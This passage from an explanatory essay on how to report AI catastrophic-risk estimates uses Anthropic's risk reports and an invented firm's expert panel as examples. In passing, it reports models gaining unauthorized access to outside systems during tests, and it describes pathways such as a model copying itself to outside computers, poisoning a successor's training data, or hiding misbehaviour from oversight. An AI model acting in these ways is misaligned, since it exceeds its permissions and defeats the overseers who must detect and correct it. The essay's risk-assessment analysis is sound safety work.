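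A developer couldn't rely on any of these three scales, because their lowest categories don't distinguish between the small probabilities found in estimates of catastrophe. The invented panel's 0.1% and a share of one in a million would both fall into the IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely". For probabilities this small, the developer would need to report the number itself.

The IPCC's other rule, to rate likelihood and confidence separately, is more useful. The IPCC bases confidence on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far it agrees. Directive 203 goes further and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that nobody mistakes "low confidence" for "unlikely". Under either rule, Anthropic would have had to split its August rating into two statements, one for its best estimate of the risk and one for how much it trusted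 that estimate.

Under EFSA's 2018 guidance, assessors should list the sources of uncertainty they can identify and give a probability or a range for the combined effect of as many as possible. They should then describe in words whatever they couldn't quantify. This stops an assessor from calculating a precise figure from the well-understood part of a problem and mentioning the rest only in an appendix.

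### Contents of a good report

A good report begins by stating the event and the exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an estimate depends on them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

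Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower, although the models behaved no better. The wider search was worthwhile because it might have uncovered more incidents, but most of the transcripts it added came from work in which an agent had little opportunity to break into anything. The higher rate is therefore the better guide to what an agent does when a test accidentally connects it to the internet. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, because these tests asked the models to hack and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's account is useful because it gives both counts and describes the search, so readers can choose the right denominator for their purpose.

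The report should also state what the definition of the event excludes. According to thezvi, the August rating covers deliberate harm by a model but not sloppy code or honest mistakes. If a bank lost $1 billion because an agent misread an instruction, the rating would not cover that accident. An insurer who thought "low" applied to all accidents would underprice the policy.

Each figure should be labelled as measured, calculated or judged. The four incidents are a measurement, and the one in 47,000 is a calculation. The belief that the next model will behave like the last is a judgement, however many transcripts support it. Without labels, readers tend to mistake the product of a judged figure and a measured one for a measurement.

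Readers also need to know who made the judgements and what they stood to gain. Anthropic rates its own models, and it raised more than $81 billion in its November 2026 stock market flotation, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it gives Anthropic an unusually large financial stake in them. The August report also includes a review by Claude, the model family under assessment. thezvi notes that Claude's review raised a real concern: the models' training may have made them look good on the tests used to assess them. Still, a model reviewing its own family may share its faults and fail to notice them, so readers should know which reviewer raised or dismissed each doubt.

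The report should include each expert's answer as well as the average, because an average can hide one alarmed expert among several calm ones. It should also give the evidence behind the severity split, whether that is drills, precursors or records from another industry, so that critics can tell which assumption to challenge.

An estimate usually depends on one judgement more than the rest, and the report should name it. For Anthropic, it is the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving traces. thezvi reports that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Most of the evidence for those claims is that nobody observed misbehaviour, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it.

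A report should state what its estimate leaves out as prominently as the estimate itself. Anthropic's argument about misalignment covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting flaws in its successor's training data. thezvi objects that Anthropic knew these eight when it designed its safeguards, so blocking them is weak evidence about pathways nobody listed. A fairer test would be to have outsiders propose pathways the designers had never seen, then check how many the safeguards block.

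The last item to report is the evidence that would change the estimate, including any failure of its assumptions. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for stopping its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any estimate from those eleven months that assumed the filters were running was wrong about those chats. Participants in the 2026 workshop recommended a register that records every assumption behind a risk model, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. They wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a failed assumption, to trigger an update, because a fixed schedule is too slow when things change quickly. The August report, published on 14 August, covered events only up to 15 July.

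### The invented firm's estimate, reported twice

A poor report on the invented firm's agents might consist of one sentence:

> An expert panel reviewed our agents using established methods and found the risk of a catastrophic accident to be very low (0.1%).

An estimate of "0.1%" looks better than "very low", but it is incomplete without its exposure, the unit the probability applies to. If 0.1% is the share of accidents that become catastrophes, the firm, which has two accidents a year, should expect a catastrophe every 500 years on average. If it is the chance per year, the average wait is 1,000 years. If it is the chance per task, the firm's 20 million tasks a year would cause 20,000 catastrophes. Readers would rule out the last meaning, but they couldn't tell which of the other two was intended.

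For a better version, suppose that the panel has six members and puts the catastrophic share between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Suppose also that this whole range comes from uncertainty about one step of the event tree, whether the harm spreads to other firms.

> We estimate a 0.7% chance that our agents will cause a catastrophic accident in the next 12 months, while carrying out about 20 million tasks. The panel members' individual answers imply probabilities from 0.02% to 2%. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends mainly on a step that nobody has observed. An accident is any unintended action by an agent that costs us or anyone else at least $1,000. We include actions that an agent knowingly took against its instructions, and exclude deliberate misuse by people. Losses with a common cause count as one accident. An accident is catastrophic if it costs at least $100 billion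 in total across everyone affected.

| Figure | Estimate | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per year | 2 | Measured | 6 in three years (95% interval 0.7 to 4.4 a year) |
| Nobody stops the agent promptly | 10% | Measured | 30 of 300 staged errors (7% to 14%) |
| The harm then spreads to other firms | 37% | Judged | Two members said 1%, two said 10%, two said nearly 100% |
| Nobody then reverses the harm in time | 10% | Measured in drills, judged for real accidents | 5 of 50 drills (3% to 22%), none involving another firm |
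| Catastrophic share of accidents | 0.37% | Calculated | 0.01% to 1%, depending on the member |
| Catastrophic accidents per year | 0.0074 | Calculated | 0.0002 to 0.02, depending on the member |

> We multiplied the probabilities of the three steps to get the full severity split of 90% minor, 6.3% serious, 3.3% severe and 0.37% catastrophic. We cannot test it against our own record, because staff promptly stopped the agent in all six accidents. The members answered alone, discussed their reasons and answered again. We used the arithmetic mean, as we had decided beforehand. The two members who said 1% work for us, the two who said nearly 100% work for an insurer that may sell us cover, and the two who said 10% are academics to whom we paid a fixed fee. The academics' answers alone would give a 0.2% chance of a catastrophic accident in the next year. We assumed that no single fault can disable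 our monitoring, network controls and backups together, but we have not yet checked this with our cloud provider. If such a fault occurred in 1% of accidents, the chance of a catastrophic accident in the next year would be about 2.7%. We expect an accident that nobody stops promptly about once in five years. Our estimate will rise to about 1.8% a year if harm spreads from the next one, and fall to about 0.1% if it does not. A count of 2,000 accidents at similar firms, none of them catastrophic, would lower the estimate to about 0.05%, but nobody collects these records. We will withdraw the estimate after 12 months, or sooner if we change the model or give the agents new permissions.

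This version takes about a page and gives critics several points to challenge. The estimate depends on six opinions about one step, and the four members with a financial interest gave the answers that suited their employers. The assumption about a single fault matters even more than the disagreement, since it could almost quadruple the estimate, and a few calls to the cloud provider might show whether it is right. The firm would learn all this by writing the report, even if nobody else read it.

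The paragraph on new evidence also shows a weakness in the panel's answers. A single accident would either raise the estimate to 1.8% or lower it to 0.1%, so 0.7% is a compromise between views that can't all be nearly right. Readers of the poor version would not have seen that disagreement.

### Objections to publishing numbers

The most common objection to numbers is that they look more precise than they are. Participants in the workshop worried that very detailed risk models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They noted that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs of parameters that may be correlated, while one with 10 has 45, and that most modellers assume there are no correlations. This is a good reason to use simple models and round the results, but a weaker reason to replace numbers with words, because "very low" hides the uncertainty without reducing it. The firm's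 summary rounds 0.74% to 0.7% and gives a hundredfold range in the next sentence, so few readers would mistake the estimate for a measurement.

The workshop also produced a better way to express the limits of an estimate, which is to state whether it is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Many participants suspected that current AI risk models give lower bounds, because a model covers only the scenarios its builders chose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls for methods of deciding which of the three an estimate is. A lower bound can help a firm compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a risk is acceptable, so a regulator who enforces a limit needs something closer to an upper bound.

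Another objection is that companies will choose convenient numbers. The invented firm could have reported the median answer of 10% for the spread of harm, which would cut its estimate to 0.2%. It could also have kept the mean but changed the exposure to a single task, and reported a risk of 1 in 2.7 billion. A firm loses much of this freedom if it fixes the event, the exposure and the method of averaging before the panel answers, and readers can try the alternatives if it publishes every member's answer. A firm that describes the risk in words has more freedom, because it can keep the same label for years and nobody can check it.

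Independent review provides a further check, but its value depends on terms such as the reviewers' access to information and their freedom to publish. These terms have varied widely across METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR's reviewers saw an unredacted version of the report and other materials. They also had non-public materials for the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication or redacted any part of it.

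Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Their agreement carries some weight, but reviewers who see only a company's own report can check its logic much better than its facts. They could not have discovered from the text alone that a filter was switched off. Workshop participants wanted reviewers who did not also sell services to the developer, and the paper suggests assigning reviewers at random so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

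Companies also fear that honest estimates will be used against them in court. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI developers already face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. According to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that incidents involving its models could bring litigation, regulatory scrutiny or damage to its reputation even if they caused no real harm. If the invented firm's agents did cause a disaster, a lawyer for the victims would quote the 0.7% and ask why the firm had carried on.

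Some workshop participants therefore proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. This should protect only the disclosure. A firm that published 0.7% and then spent nothing on safeguards should still be held responsible for the accident, or firms could gain immunity just by publishing a report. The participants also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that people in aviation can report problems without going to the regulator. A similar body for AI could collect accident counts from many firms and publish only the totals, which would give the invented firm data on the 2,000 accidents it needs.

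The remaining objection is that a detailed report can help attackers. A table that gives the miss rate of a firm's monitoring software tells a criminal how many attempts to make. The workshop's answer was tiered disclosure, in which the public receives the broad findings and trusted technical bodies receive the detailed scenarios and parameters. For the invented firm, the tiers might look like this:

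| Reader | What the firm would disclose |
|---|---|
| The public | Event, exposure, final estimate and range, the panel's interests, the judgement that matters most, and omissions in general terms |
| Regulators and insurers | Every figure in the table, each member's answers and reasons, and the untested assumption about a single fault |
| Independent reviewers | Test logs, drill results, and details of how each safeguard works and fails |

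Anthropic already uses a version of this system. It says it removed text from the public report on Mythos Preview that might aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets, and gave the full version to an internal team whose job is to find faults in it. The security reason is easy to accept for a description of how to defeat a filter. Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess, since an embarrassing test result may also be commercially sensitive. A reviewer who has read the full text can help by stating publicly how much the company removed, for what kinds of reasons, and whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.
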